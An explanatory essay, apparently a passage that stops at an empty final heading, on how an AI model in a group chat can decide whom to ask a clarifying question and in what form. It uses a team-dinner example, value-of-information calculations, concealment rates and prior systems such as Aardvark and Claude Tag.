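# Directing clarifying questions to specific participants in a group conversation

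## Asking a question when several people are in the conversation

A clarifying question asks for a fact or preference that a task requires but the request left out. For example, someone who tells an AI assistant to book a table for Friday often doesn't give a time, so the assistant has to guess or ask. In a workplace channel or group chat with several people, the assistant also has other decisions to make, starting with whom to ask.

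A lone user generally knows the missing fact, will be affected by the result, and has the right to decide. In a group, these may be true of different people, which makes it harder to choose whom to ask. The person with the authority to decide may not know the fact, and whoever does know it may have little stake in the result. Everyone in the conversation also sees the question, even if it doesn't concern them, and someone who is only guessing may answer it.

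### A dinner for four

Suppose an assistant has to book a dinner for a team of four who share one chat with it. Ana manages the team, Chloe has just joined, and Ben and Dev are the other members. Two places have a free table, a bistro up a flight of stairs and a canteen on the ground floor. The assistant does not know whether Dev can climb stairs.

Dev knows whether he can get up to the bistro. He also has the largest *stake*, which is how much a participant gains or loses by the decision. If the assistant books the bistro and he can't get up there, he loses the whole evening, whereas Ben and Chloe would only miss a somewhat better meal if it books somewhere else. Ana can overrule any choice of restaurant, but she may never have thought about whether Dev can climb stairs. Ben may have noticed that Dev always waits for the lift and so be able to make a fair guess, but sharing it in the chat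 would tell Ana and Chloe something Dev had perhaps kept to himself. Chloe might prefer the bistro but doubt that she should say so as a newcomer.

Chloe hesitates partly because of *status*, a participant's rank or esteem in the group. Ana's status is formal because it comes with her job. Ben could have informal status if the others tend to go along with his taste in restaurants.

### The parts of the decision

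The assistant doesn't have to ask anyone. It could book the canteen, which all four can enter whether or not Dev can use stairs, and that is sensible if nobody cares much about the food. It could also check the bistro's website for a lift without troubling the group. Asking a person is useful only if some answer would change the booking. The *value of information* is how much better the assistant expects its decision to be after an answer than before it. The assistant has to weigh this against the *cost of asking*, which is the time, interruption, embarrassment and loss of privacy that a question causes. In a group, these effects are spread unevenly. All four people stop to read a message about stairs, but only Dev risks embarrassment.

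If the assistant asks, it needs a *respondent*, the person (or participant's AI agent) whose answer it seeks. Dev is the obvious respondent for a question about stairs, and Ana for one about what the company will pay for.

The content of the question depends partly on who receives it. If the assistant asks Dev "Can you climb stairs?", it is asking for a fact about his body. If it asks "Bistro or canteen?", he only has to choose, so he can protect himself without explaining anything. But if he answers "either is fine", the assistant still doesn't know whether he can climb stairs, since he might rather not say that he can't. The *concealment rate* is the probability that a person who has a need or objection does not disclose it when asked. If Ben has no trouble with stairs and says nothing, he doesn't count towards this rate because he has nothing to disclose.

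Timing also matters, partly because the table may be taken. Dev can simply give information if he answers before anyone has expressed a view, but once Ana, his manager, has written that she loves the bistro, the same answer contradicts her.

There remains the form of the question. A *named question* goes to one participant by name, while a *group question* goes to everyone and anyone may answer it. A *public question* is one that all participants can see, along with its answer, and only the respondent can see a *private question*. For the dinner, the main possibilities look like this:

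| Form | Possible wording | Who may answer | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named and public | "Dev, are stairs all right for you?" in the shared chat | Dev, though others can cut in | All four |
| Group and public | "Does anyone need a place without stairs?" in the shared chat | Anyone | All four |
| Named and private | "Are stairs all right for you?" in a direct message to Dev | Dev | Dev |
| Private, sent to each person | "Do you need a place without stairs?" in four direct messages | Each for himself or herself | Each sees only his or her own |

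An assistant should choose whom to ask and how to ask together. If it first picks the best respondent and only then the form, it will pick Dev, and it may then name him in the shared chat. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then learn that the assistant suspects something about Dev before he has typed anything. A question to the whole group reveals much less, but each of the four can leave it to someone else, and the usual rules of turn-taking don't oblige anyone in particular to answer. Four direct messages avoid singling Dev out but interrupt three other people, probably for nothing. So Dev may be the right person to ask in private but not in the shared chat.

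The assistant here has its own task, booking a restaurant, and asks questions to do it well. A *facilitator*, by contrast, is a person or program that manages a discussion without deciding its outcome. A facilitator might ask Chloe a question just so that she speaks, even if her answer doesn't affect the booking.

### Who hears the question

In *Using language*, Clark (1996) treats language use as joint action, something people do together, like two dancers waltzing. In one of his examples, Alan points at a sidewalk and asks Barbara whether she saw his dog run by. For this to work, Barbara has to pay attention, take in the words and the gesture, and recognise that Alan wants *her* to say whether she saw the dog. Both rely on their *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions they believe they share. With only two people present, Barbara can easily tell that Alan means her. When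 a question is put to a group, each reader also has to work out who is meant to answer, and readers can come to different conclusions.

Barbara is the addressee. Describing larger groups requires more roles, and the sociologist Erving Goffman supplied many of them by dividing the single category of "the hearer". *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) recounts that he separated ratified participants, who have a recognised place in the conversation, from unratified ones, and addressed hearers from unaddressed ones. He also treated bystanders and eavesdroppers as distinct roles. Linguists and psychologists now commonly distinguish the *addressee*, to whom the speaker directs an utterance, from a *side participant*, who belongs to the conversation but is not the addressee at that moment, and an *overhearer*, who does not belong to it. An overhearer is a bystander if the speaker knows that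 he or she is there, and an eavesdropper if not.

When the assistant writes "Dev, are stairs all right for you?", Dev is the addressee and the other three are side participants. A colleague who reads the chat over Chloe's shoulder is an overhearer. These roles apply only to that utterance. If the next message asks Ana about the budget, Dev becomes a side participant. The *audience* of a question is the participants who see it and its answer but were not asked. For the question to Dev, the audience is Ana, Ben and Chloe.

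In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) found that speakers treated silent side participants differently from people who merely overheard. In their experiment, a director talked with two partners in succession, and each pair had to arrange a set of unusual figures. With the first partner, directors began with long, indefinite descriptions and moved to short, definite ones as common ground built up. They kept using the short references with a second partner who had been a silent side participant in the first conversation. Their references became less efficient with a second partner who had not been a participant, even one who had heard the first conversation and seen the figures.

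Odd shapes are very different from someone's health, so applying this finding to the dinner is an inference. Still, it suggests that asking a question publicly also makes the answer shared knowledge. If Dev writes in the chat that he can't do stairs, Ana, Ben and Chloe will all know that the others know it too, and nobody will wonder why the assistant chose the canteen. If he tells only the assistant, the other three won't know, and the assistant will have to book the canteen without giving the reason, which Ana may well ask for.

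A public answer has higher stakes in written chat than in speech. Clark lists ten features of face-to-face conversation, including that the medium fades quickly and that the participants' actions leave no record. Group chat messages remain, so someone who joins the team in March can scroll up and read what Dev wrote in January. The number of people who see his answer can keep growing long after he gives it.

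### Shared assistants in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has advertised a use similar to the dinner. In November 2025, *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan that let users bring up to twenty people into a conversation with ChatGPT through a link. The suggested uses included organising a group dinner and finding a restaurant to suit everyone's tastes. OpenAI began to extend the feature worldwide a week later. According to the company, ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided from the context when to respond and when to stay quiet, and anyone who wanted a reply could mention it by name.

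The company also kept each user's personal ChatGPT memory out of the group. This protects people, but it also means that if Dev had told ChatGPT about his trouble with stairs in a private conversation, the assistant in the group chat would still have had to ask. OpenAI soon retired group chats. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join them from July 9, 2026, and existing ones were to become read-only.

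Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June 2026 as a beta for business customers (*Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). It puts the company's Claude model into Slack, a workplace chat service. One Claude serves a whole channel, and everyone there can see what it is working on. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude answers every direct message, and it answers in any thread (the replies under one message) that it has already joined unless someone has told it not to. It sometimes replies to other messages in a channel when it can answer a question or pick up a task. Writing "@Claude" guarantees a response, with a few exceptions such as channels shared with another company.

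The way Claude decides when to speak unprompted has changed since the launch. At first, a small classifier looked at each new message in isolation and made a yes-or-no decision. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), published in August, describes a replacement in which Claude considers the wider channel, then replies briefly, starts longer work in a thread, passes the message to work already under way, or says nothing. Anthropic grades these choices against a rubric that includes how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is, and whether a person is better suited to respond. It reports that Claude's judgment about when to speak unprompted improved by roughly 30%, but gives no test set for that figure.

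The last item in that rubric is related to the dinner problem, but it tells Claude when to leave a question to a human, whereas the dinner assistant has a question of its own. Anthropic's *Triage requests* is closer. It describes a standing instruction that a team can give Claude to check each request for duplicates, answer it if an answer exists, and otherwise route it to "the right owner". The assistant does choose a person here, but it chooses by responsibility and passes on somebody else's request.

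Some of the product's ordinary rules would affect how a clarifying question gets answered. Anthropic explains that anyone in a channel can steer a running task by replying in its thread, no matter who started the task. This helps when a colleague remembers a missing document. But if Claude asked in the thread about stairs, Ben could reply that Dev will be fine, and the rule would not give Dev's own answer more weight. Dev also could not fully take back an answer, because Claude keeps the version it has already read even if he deletes the reply in Slack.

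A direct message would let Dev answer privately. Anthropic describes one-to-one messages as the place for personal tasks, which run on the user's own account. Sharing an answer from there with the team is more awkward, because when Claude posts in a public channel on a request made in a direct message, it adds the name of the person who approved the post. If Dev asked Claude this way to tell the team that the dinner must be on the ground floor, his name would appear under the message.

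### What researchers have studied

Research on conversations with more than two parties has paid close attention to whom a system should address, but mostly when it is answering someone. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (Sapkota, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviews over 70 articles, mainly from after 2021, and sorts the field into eleven tasks, none of which is choosing whom to question. Four tasks concern the participants' states of mind, including recognising emotions, and four concern understanding the conversation, including summarising it and untangling its threads. The other three are detecting when a turn ends and who should speak next, selecting an addressee, and producing a response.

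Choosing whom to ask could count as part of addressee selection, since a response can be a question, but the usual benchmark doesn't test whether a system picks the best person to ask. It uses logs of an online chat about the Ubuntu operating system and counts a choice as right if it matches the person whom the message's writer actually addressed. The best system that Sapkota and colleagues list is right about 85% of the time. The logs don't record whether someone else in the channel knew more, or would have answered more frankly in private, so a system could score perfectly by learning only whom people tend to address.

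Work on complete assistants for group chats has kept the same emphasis. In *GroupGPT*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) credit an earlier framework, MUCA, with first formalising the design problem as what to say, when to respond and whom to answer, and they use the same scheme for their own assistant. They built a dataset of 2,500 segments from nearly 50 real group chats, labelled with what an assistant should do at that point: stay silent, give emotional support, offer a suggestion, correct a fact, add background knowledge, or adjust the tone to keep the peace. A small model trained on these labels watches the chat and picks one of the six actions, and a larger model then writes the message.

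None of the six is a request for information the assistant needs. The larger model could still phrase a suggestion as a question, so such an assistant might well ask the team about stairs. But the labels give the small model no examples of moments when the assistant should have asked for information, and they don't indicate which participant could have supplied it.

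## What each person's answer is worth

The assistant can put a number on each possible respondent. For a question q to person i, the value of asking is

V(i, q) = E[max U(a | y)] − max U(a) − c(i, q)

Here a is an action, such as booking the bistro, and y is the answer i gives. U(a) is the action's *expected utility*, the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks they are. U(a | y) is the same average after the assistant hears y and revises its beliefs. "Max" picks the best action, and E averages over the answers i might give, since the assistant doesn't yet know which one it will get. The first two terms together are the value of information, and c(i, q) is the cost of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to an assistant with a single user and traces it to decision theorists of the 1960s.

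The middle term is the same whoever the assistant asks, because it describes the booking the assistant would make now. People therefore differ only in how much their answers would improve the booking and how much trouble it is to ask them. An answer improves the booking less if the person probably doesn't know the fact, may not reply before the table is taken, or may not tell the truth. Even a reliable answer has no value if it couldn't change the booking.

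In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that take the initiative, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) add permission to this account. They say an answer has positive information value only if it changes the assistant's beliefs, what it has authority to do, or the value of its possible actions. So Ana's approval of the bistro's prices could be worth having even if the assistant was already sure she would give it.

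### Dev or Ben

Suppose the bistro is worth 10 to the group if Dev can climb the stairs and −10 if he can't, while the canteen is worth 6 either way. The assistant estimates a 0.3 chance that he can't. Booking the bistro without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so the assistant books the canteen and gets 6.

If Dev always tells the truth, the assistant can book the bistro when he can climb the stairs and the canteen when he can't. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, which makes his answer worth 2.8 before subtracting the penalty for asking. All of this gain comes from the cases in which Dev can climb the stairs, because the assistant would have booked the canteen anyway if it hadn't asked.

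Now suppose Ben can only guess, and that he is right 80% of the time whether or not Dev can climb stairs.

| Ben's answer | Chance of this answer | Chance that Dev can climb stairs, given this answer | Best booking | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He can" | 0.62 | 0.90 | Bistro | 8.06 |
| "He can't" | 0.38 | 0.37 | Canteen | 6 |

Averaging the two rows gives 7.28, so Ben's answer is worth 1.28. It has value because it can change the booking. With these utilities, the bistro is the better choice only if the assistant is more than 80% sure that Dev can climb stairs, and Ben's "he can" raises its confidence from 70% to 90%. If Ben were right only 60% of the time, "he can" would raise it to just 78%, and the assistant would book the canteen whatever he said. His answer would still be evidence about Dev, but it would be worth nothing for this decision. Asking Ben is worthwhile only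 if he is right more than about 63% of the time.

Some systems instead choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a request before and after a simulated reply from the user, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and picks the clarifying question that most reduces the spread among the groups. This ignores how much is at stake. If the team is equally likely to want the table by the window or the one by the door, learning which they want removes one bit of uncertainty. Learning whether Dev can climb stairs removes only 0.88 bits, because the assistant already thinks he probably can. A system that considers only uncertainty would therefore ask about the table first, even though the wrong table would hardly matter and the wrong restaurant would ruin Dev's evening.

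The value of asking Dev also depends on whether he replies in time. If he misses half his messages for reasons unrelated to stairs, asking him is worth half as much, 1.4. If he answers fewer than about 46% of them, Ben's guess is worth more than asking Dev.

When both reply, Dev's answer is worth 1.52 more than Ben's, so the assistant should ask Dev unless the burden of asking him is at least 1.52 greater. Asking Ben may not be less of a burden, because a question can affect people other than the one who answers it. Asking "Ben, can Dev manage stairs?" in the shared chat exposes Dev at least as much as asking him directly, and he then has to watch a colleague answer for him.

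### What happens if Dev conceals his need

Suppose Dev always tells the truth if he can climb stairs, but if he can't, he writes "it's fine" with probability *d*, his concealment rate. An assistant that believes him then books the bistro, which he can't get up to, and the group gets −10 instead of the canteen's 6. This loss of 16 occurs with probability 0.3*d*, so the question to Dev is now worth 2.8 − 4.8*d*.

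| Concealment rate | Value if the assistant believes "it's fine" | Value if it allows for concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7/12 (about 0.58) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |

An assistant that believes "it's fine" does worse than one that never asks when the rate is above 7/12. At a rate of 1, Dev gives the same answer whatever the truth, so the trusting assistant always books the bistro, for an expected value of 4. If it hadn't asked, it would have booked the canteen, for an expected value of 6.

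The last column describes an assistant that knows Dev's concealment rate, *d*, and uses it to interpret his reply. After "it's fine", it puts the chance that he can climb stairs at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*d*). This stays above the 80% it needs to book the bistro as long as *d* is below 7/12, so in that range it books exactly as the trusting assistant does. Above 7/12, it books the canteen whatever Dev writes, so it gains nothing from asking and still incurs the penalty for asking.

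*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the general result that explains why the last column never goes below zero. Before subtracting any penalty for asking, an answer can't lower the expected utility of an agent that has the right probabilities for each answer, revises its beliefs accordingly and then takes the best action. The trusting assistant has the wrong probabilities because it assumes that Dev never conceals anything. Allowing for some concealment isn't enough either. If the assistant puts Dev's rate of concealment at 0.3 when it is really 0.7, it will still book the bistro after "it's fine", and the question will be worth −0.56.

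Concealment can also change whom to ask. If Dev conceals his need more than about 32% of the time, his answer is worth less than Ben's, even though Dev knows the truth and Ben is guessing. How often Dev conceals it may depend on who is watching. Suppose he would do so 40% of the time in the shared chat but 10% of the time in a direct message (these figures are invented). His answer would then be worth 0.88 in the chat and 2.32 in private. The value of Ben's guess is between the two, so the best person to ask depends on whether Dev would be asked in the chat or in private.

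Dev might instead conceal his need by not replying. As long as the assistant doesn't treat silence as a yes, it will fall back on the canteen, which suits him, so silence does much less harm here than a false "it's fine". If the assistant had started out thinking there was only a 10% chance that the stairs were a problem for Dev, it would have favoured the bistro, and he could have missed the evening because he didn't reply.

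### Asking a second person

Once Dev has truthfully answered, nobody else can tell the assistant anything useful about whether he can climb stairs. When people are guessing, the value of a second answer depends on where their guesses come from. Suppose Ana, like Ben, would be right about Dev 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Asking both of them is worth 1.6. Ana's answer would be worth 1.28 by itself but adds only 0.32 to Ben's, because it can change the booking only if Ben has said that Dev can climb stairs. If Ana knows only what Ben told her, she will repeat his answer, right or wrong, and hers adds nothing.

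An assistant that doesn't notice the repetition can do worse than if it hadn't asked at all. Suppose two people are each right 60% of the time, so neither is worth asking alone. If they judge independently and both say that Dev can climb stairs, the assistant can be 84% sure, which is enough to book the bistro, and asking the pair is worth 0.24. But if one is repeating the other, the assistant should be only 78% sure after two matching answers. An assistant that treats the answers as independent will book the bistro anyway and do 0.24 worse on average than if it had never asked.

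Asking several people can be worth more or less than the sum of what each answer is worth alone. *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (1989) raises a similar difficulty with unknown facts: analysts normally value information about one fact at a time, but a decision-maker may have to choose which set to buy.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this loss for sources that estimate a quantity. They found that sources with related errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. Suppose the assistant wants to know how many minutes it takes to walk to the canteen, and ten colleagues give equally accurate estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging all ten is about as precise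 as averaging 1.8 independent estimates, and adding more such estimates would never bring this above 2.

Team members are likely to rely on the same evidence because they read the same messages and hear the same stories. If Dev once joked about hating stairs and everyone remembers it, three confident replies may all be based on that joke. The assistant would learn more from someone with separate evidence, such as a colleague who has climbed stairs with him.

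### Whose utility the assistant counts

The figures of 10, −10 and 6 are totals for the group, and many different divisions among the four people would produce them. Here is one:

| Outcome | Dev | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro, and Dev can climb stairs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Bistro, and he can't | −17.5 | 2.5 | −10 |
| Canteen | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Dev has by far the most to lose from a wrong booking, but everyone gains equally from a truthful answer. The answer lets the group go to the bistro if he can climb stairs, in which case each person gains 1. The chance of that is 70%, so each person's expected gain is 0.7. If being asked in front of his colleagues embarrasses Dev enough to lower his utility by 1, the question still raises the group's total expected utility by 1.8, but it leaves him 0.3 worse off. An assistant that adds up everyone's utility would ask it.

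If Dev conceals his need and the assistant believes him, each of the others gets the better dinner and gains 1 compared with the canteen, while Dev loses 19. The assistant could therefore learn very little from the others' satisfaction with the booking about whether it was right to believe him.

The best person to ask may change if the assistant works only for Ana, perhaps because she made the request. On the figures above, Ana prefers the bistro whether or not Dev can manage the stairs, so his answer wouldn't change the booking and is worth nothing. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that Ana prefers the canteen by 1. Asking her which she would like is then worth 0.3, and she becomes the person to ask. If the assistant counts all four people equally, her answer is worth nothing because the assistant would book the canteen either way, while Dev's is still worth more than 2.

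Dev's answer can matter even if the assistant gives his utility little weight. If the assistant otherwise counts only Ana's utility, a "no" from Dev changes the booking once the weight on his utility exceeds a nineteenth of the weight on hers. The formula doesn't determine these weights, so someone has to decide how much each person counts before the assistant can calculate whom to ask.

### Systems that do this for one user

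Designers of dialogue systems have long used value of information. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes a computer receptionist for Microsoft's campus that used it to choose what to find out from a visitor. An exact calculation has to consider every sequence of questions that might follow, so the paper recommends a "greedy" shortcut that values only the next question. Two systems from 2026 also look one question ahead, but they get the probabilities from a language model.

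Dong and colleagues' assistant starts with a list of possibilities, such as the diseases a patient might have, and asks the language model how likely each one is. The model then predicts how the user would answer a question if each possibility were true, and estimates the probabilities again after each imagined answer. The assistant compares the value of its best action before and after the answers, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest resulting value, or acts if no question is worth the penalty. It uses only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to limit the number of imagined answers.

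They tested it on guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending a flight, and shopping online with details removed from the request. To check whether the assistant asks more when more is at stake, they made the reward for a correct diagnosis ten times that for a correct animal. It did ask more in the pair of games they describe. When the animal was an alpaca, the value-of-information rule stopped after eight questions, while a rule that waited for 90% confidence would have continued to the seventeenth. With a patient, the confidence rule stopped at the ninth question with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information rule continued to the thirteenth and changed the diagnosis.

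The overall scores are more mixed. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, Dong and colleagues combined the animal and disease games and compared their rule with the best of several simpler ones, each tuned in advance:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
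| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The assistant beat tuned rivals at the three lower costs without any tuning, which is impressive. But at the highest cost, it would have done better never to ask. That shouldn't happen on average if it asks only when a question is worth more than its cost, so the model presumably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less accurate for diseases than for animals. A group assistant could likewise overestimate how much Dev's answers would help and interrupt him unnecessarily.

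REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, handles open-ended requests. In their question-answering test, the language model generates five things the user might have meant and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts five questions, simulates an answer to each under each of the five meanings, and estimates how good its final reply would be. REVOIR sets one word limit for what the user has to read and another for what the user has to write, and applies a penalty that grows steadily with the number of words over either limit.

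REVOIR can also account for the possibility that the user may correct it after it acts, so acting can be another way to get information. With a small Llama model and the tightest budget, it asked 1.94 questions per conversation when its first reply was final and 1.00 when the simulated user could correct it. A dinner assistant could announce that it will book the bistro unless someone objects. Dev's concealment rate would matter just as much there, because he would have to contradict a plan in front of everyone.

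In the same test, at the largest budget, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, while a version that chose questions to reduce uncertainty asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. Answering immediately scored 0.495, so the improvement from asking questions was fairly modest. A more computationally demanding method, which sampled twenty attempts and took a majority vote on whether to ask, scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564. In a second test, a simulated household robot had to cook while respecting preferences it hadn't been told, such as non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

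Sometimes the best reply covered every possibility. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film, and its direct answers of this kind scored higher than any method that asked questions. In the dinner example, the canteen is the option that covers every possibility. If it were worth 9 instead of 6, Dev's truthful answer would be worth only 0.7.

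Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested the methods with simulated users who sometimes dodged a question with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." When this happened 20% of the time, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers of the methods compared, as long as its first reply was final. This is encouraging for dealing with unhelpful respondents, but the assistant can tell from a dodge that it hasn't learned anything. "It's fine" from someone who can't climb stairs looks like a useful answer. Neither system was tested with users who conceal things in this way.

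### What a group assistant would need

Both systems assume a single user who knows what they want and whose interests the assistant shares. For a group, the assistant needs to model each person's answers separately. It has to predict what Dev would write in the shared chat and in a direct message if he couldn't climb stairs, and how often Ben would be wrong. It also needs to know whose answers come from the same source, how to weigh four people's interests, and whom each question would burden.

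The search would grow but remain manageable. In the question-answering test, REVOIR considers five questions under five meanings, which makes 25 imagined answers. Doing this for four people, both in public and in private, would make 200. Making those answers realistic would be harder, since the model would have to predict how a particular employee replies in front of his manager.

In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labelled. *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization* (2023) reviews methods for choosing among information sources that differ in reliability, accuracy and cost. Most of the evidence may not carry over to people, because earlier studies of this kind used machine-learning models in place of human annotators, according to *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026). Its own tests use labels from real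 people, who can be wrong or refuse to answer. But a label normally doesn't affect the person who gives it, whereas the booking will affect Dev.

A question in a shared chat can also change the situation it is about. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof that answers can't do harm assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* drops that assumption and extends the calculation to business rivals, who may react when they learn that someone is investigating. Colleagues react too. Ana might read the question about stairs, decide that the bistro would look inconsiderate, and rule it out before Dev has replied. If he then writes that he can climb stairs, his answer is true but has no value because the bistro has already been ruled out.

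## Finding out who holds the answer

Only Dev knows for certain whether he can climb stairs, so the assistant knows whom to ask. It's harder to tell who can answer other questions about the dinner. Suppose the assistant needs to know whether the bistro will invoice the company, because otherwise somebody has to pay for four people on a personal card. Whoever arranged the last team dinner there probably knows, but nobody has told the assistant who that was.

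It lacks what psychologists call a *transactive memory system*, a group's shared awareness of who knows what. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) traces the idea to Wegner, who described people as keeping a directory of their colleagues' expertise. The directory only records who has the information, so Ana may not know whether the bistro sends invoices but still know that Ben would.

### Estimating who knows

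An assistant can keep a similar directory, with the probability that each person knows about each topic. This probability affects the value of asking someone in the same way as the chance that they reply, as long as people who don't know the answer say so.

The assistant can start from job titles. Ana approves expenses, so it might estimate a 40% chance that she knows about the invoice and a 10% chance for everyone else. It then updates these estimates using earlier messages. Suppose Ben once wrote "I'll sort out the bistro again", and someone who knows about the invoice is nine times as likely to write this as someone who doesn't. The odds that Ben knows go from 1:9 to 9:9, which is a 50% chance. Reactions are weaker evidence. Dev's thumbs-up under Ben's message suggests that Dev read it, but is little evidence of whether he knows how Ben paid.

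If the assistant asks Ben and he replies "Ask Dev, he paid", it should lower its estimate that Ben has the answer and raise its estimate that Dev does. It has also learned that Ben knows who handles what, so it may be worth asking him who to ask, even on subjects he knows nothing about. Referrals can be wrong, though. If each one is right 70% of the time, two in a row lead to the right person 49% of the time, and by then the assistant has interrupted three people.

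Much of this evidence goes stale. If a fifth of the responsibilities in a company change hands each year, a correct profile has about a 51% chance of still being correct three years later. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge through AI agents, argues that people stop updating such directories when their workload rises. It proposes that AI systems record decisions and their context automatically instead. This would help, but an assistant that learns from messages will tend to overrate people who write a lot and may miss an expert who rarely posts.

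Even an up-to-date profile can leave the assistant with too many candidates if it is vague. For example, "Ben handles team events" doesn't indicate whether he deals with payment. A stale profile is a different problem because it can lead the assistant to confidently ask the wrong person.

Some teams of AI agents already keep records of this kind. The memory system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) stores a profile of each agent's abilities, along with patterns of teamwork, and uses them to assign roles. Software agents are easier to profile than colleagues because a developer can test them repeatedly.

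### Aardvark and the office robots

Aardvark, which opened to outside users in 2009, did this for tens of thousands of people. A user sent it a question, usually by instant message or text, and it looked for someone in the user's extended social network who could answer. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Social Search Engine* (Horowitz and Kamvar, 2010) describes how it estimated what each user knew. Users listed at least three topics they knew about, and their friends could add more. Software extracted others from profile pages, status updates and messages. Aardvark also learned from the questions people declined and from bad feedback on their answers.

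It scored person *i* for question *q* by adding up over topics *t*:

p(i | q) = Σ p(i | t) × p(t | q)

Here p(t | q) is the probability that the question is about topic *t*, and p(i | t) is how strongly Aardvark associated that topic with person *i*. Suppose the invoice question is 70% about expenses and 30% about restaurants. If Ana scores 0.6 on expenses and 0.1 on restaurants, her total is 0.45. Ben scores 0.2 and 0.7, so his total is 0.35. Aardvark multiplied this total by a score for how well the person matched the asker, based partly on mutual friends and writing style. It also favoured people who were online and hadn't had a request recently.

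Horowitz and Kamvar call p(i | q) the probability that person i will answer question q successfully, but it behaves more like a share of the group's expertise. If Ana and Ben were equally expert and nobody else knew anything, each would get about a half, even if both were certain to know the answer. These shares are fine for ranking people, but to calculate the value of asking a question, the assistant needs each person's own chance of knowing the answer.

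In Aardvark's last month of data, 87.7% of questions got at least one answer, and the median wait was under seven minutes. Aardvark still contacted many people who didn't answer. For three restaurant questions that Horowitz and Kamvar describe, it approached 17 people and got six answers. The service worked despite this partly because about 65% of its questions were at least partly subjective, such as requests for recommendations, and many people can recommend a restaurant.

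It also limited the trouble a wrong guess caused the person it contacted. It first asked whether they would take a question on, say, tennis, and they could decline without anyone else knowing. They could also ask why it had picked them and then correct their profile, which helps keep the directory up to date.

CoBot, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University, had far fewer people to choose from. It could navigate an office building but had no arms, so it needed people to press lift buttons. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) had it wait by the lift first and then choose an office to visit. The formula for choosing accounted for travel, interruption, and the chances that the occupant was in, willing to help and able to do so.

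They also surveyed 50 people online about when they would help. The answers depended on meetings and on how often and how recently the robot had asked. When asked to imagine leaving their office to help, 69% said they would do so again within eight hours if nobody else had been at the lift, compared with 47% if they had found someone there who could have pressed the button. People might behave differently in practice, but these answers suggest that unnecessary requests make people less willing to help again.

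A robot can also learn about people from their replies. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) simulated two people who answered 70% and 40% of requests. After 5,000 runs, the robot estimated 67% and 41%. Those estimates are accurate, but no team would give an assistant that much practice, so the assistant will depend heavily on its starting estimates.

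The robot couldn't always determine its location, so it could attribute a neighbour's silence to someone who always answered. An assistant that sends a direct message can tell who didn't reply, but not why. Rosenthal and colleagues also assumed that an unanswered request had bothered nobody. But in a chat, someone may well read the question, look for the answer and give up without replying.

### Facts, preferences and authority

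A factual question, such as whether the bistro sends invoices, has the same answer no matter who supplies it, but only the person who holds a preference can settle a question about it. Ben can guess whether Chloe would rather have fish, but the assistant doesn't need a directory to know that it should ask Chloe.

Ana decides whether the company will pay for wine. Until she has decided, nobody can know the answer, though Ben may be good at predicting it. If he writes "wine is fine", the assistant has to work out whether he is passing on her decision or saying what he hopes it will be.

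Authority, knowledge and taste each require different evidence. A job title is a good guide to someone's authority but a very poor guide to their taste. Someone who often writes about expenses may know the rules perfectly but be unable to approve a purchase. The assistant should therefore keep separate records of what each person is allowed to decide and what they probably know.

One request can involve all of these. To book a set menu, the assistant might have to ask Ben what it costs, Ana whether the company will pay, and Chloe whether she would enjoy it. If it asks Ana all three questions, she may answer each confidently, but she has the final say only on whether the company will pay.

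### Searching an organisation for an answer

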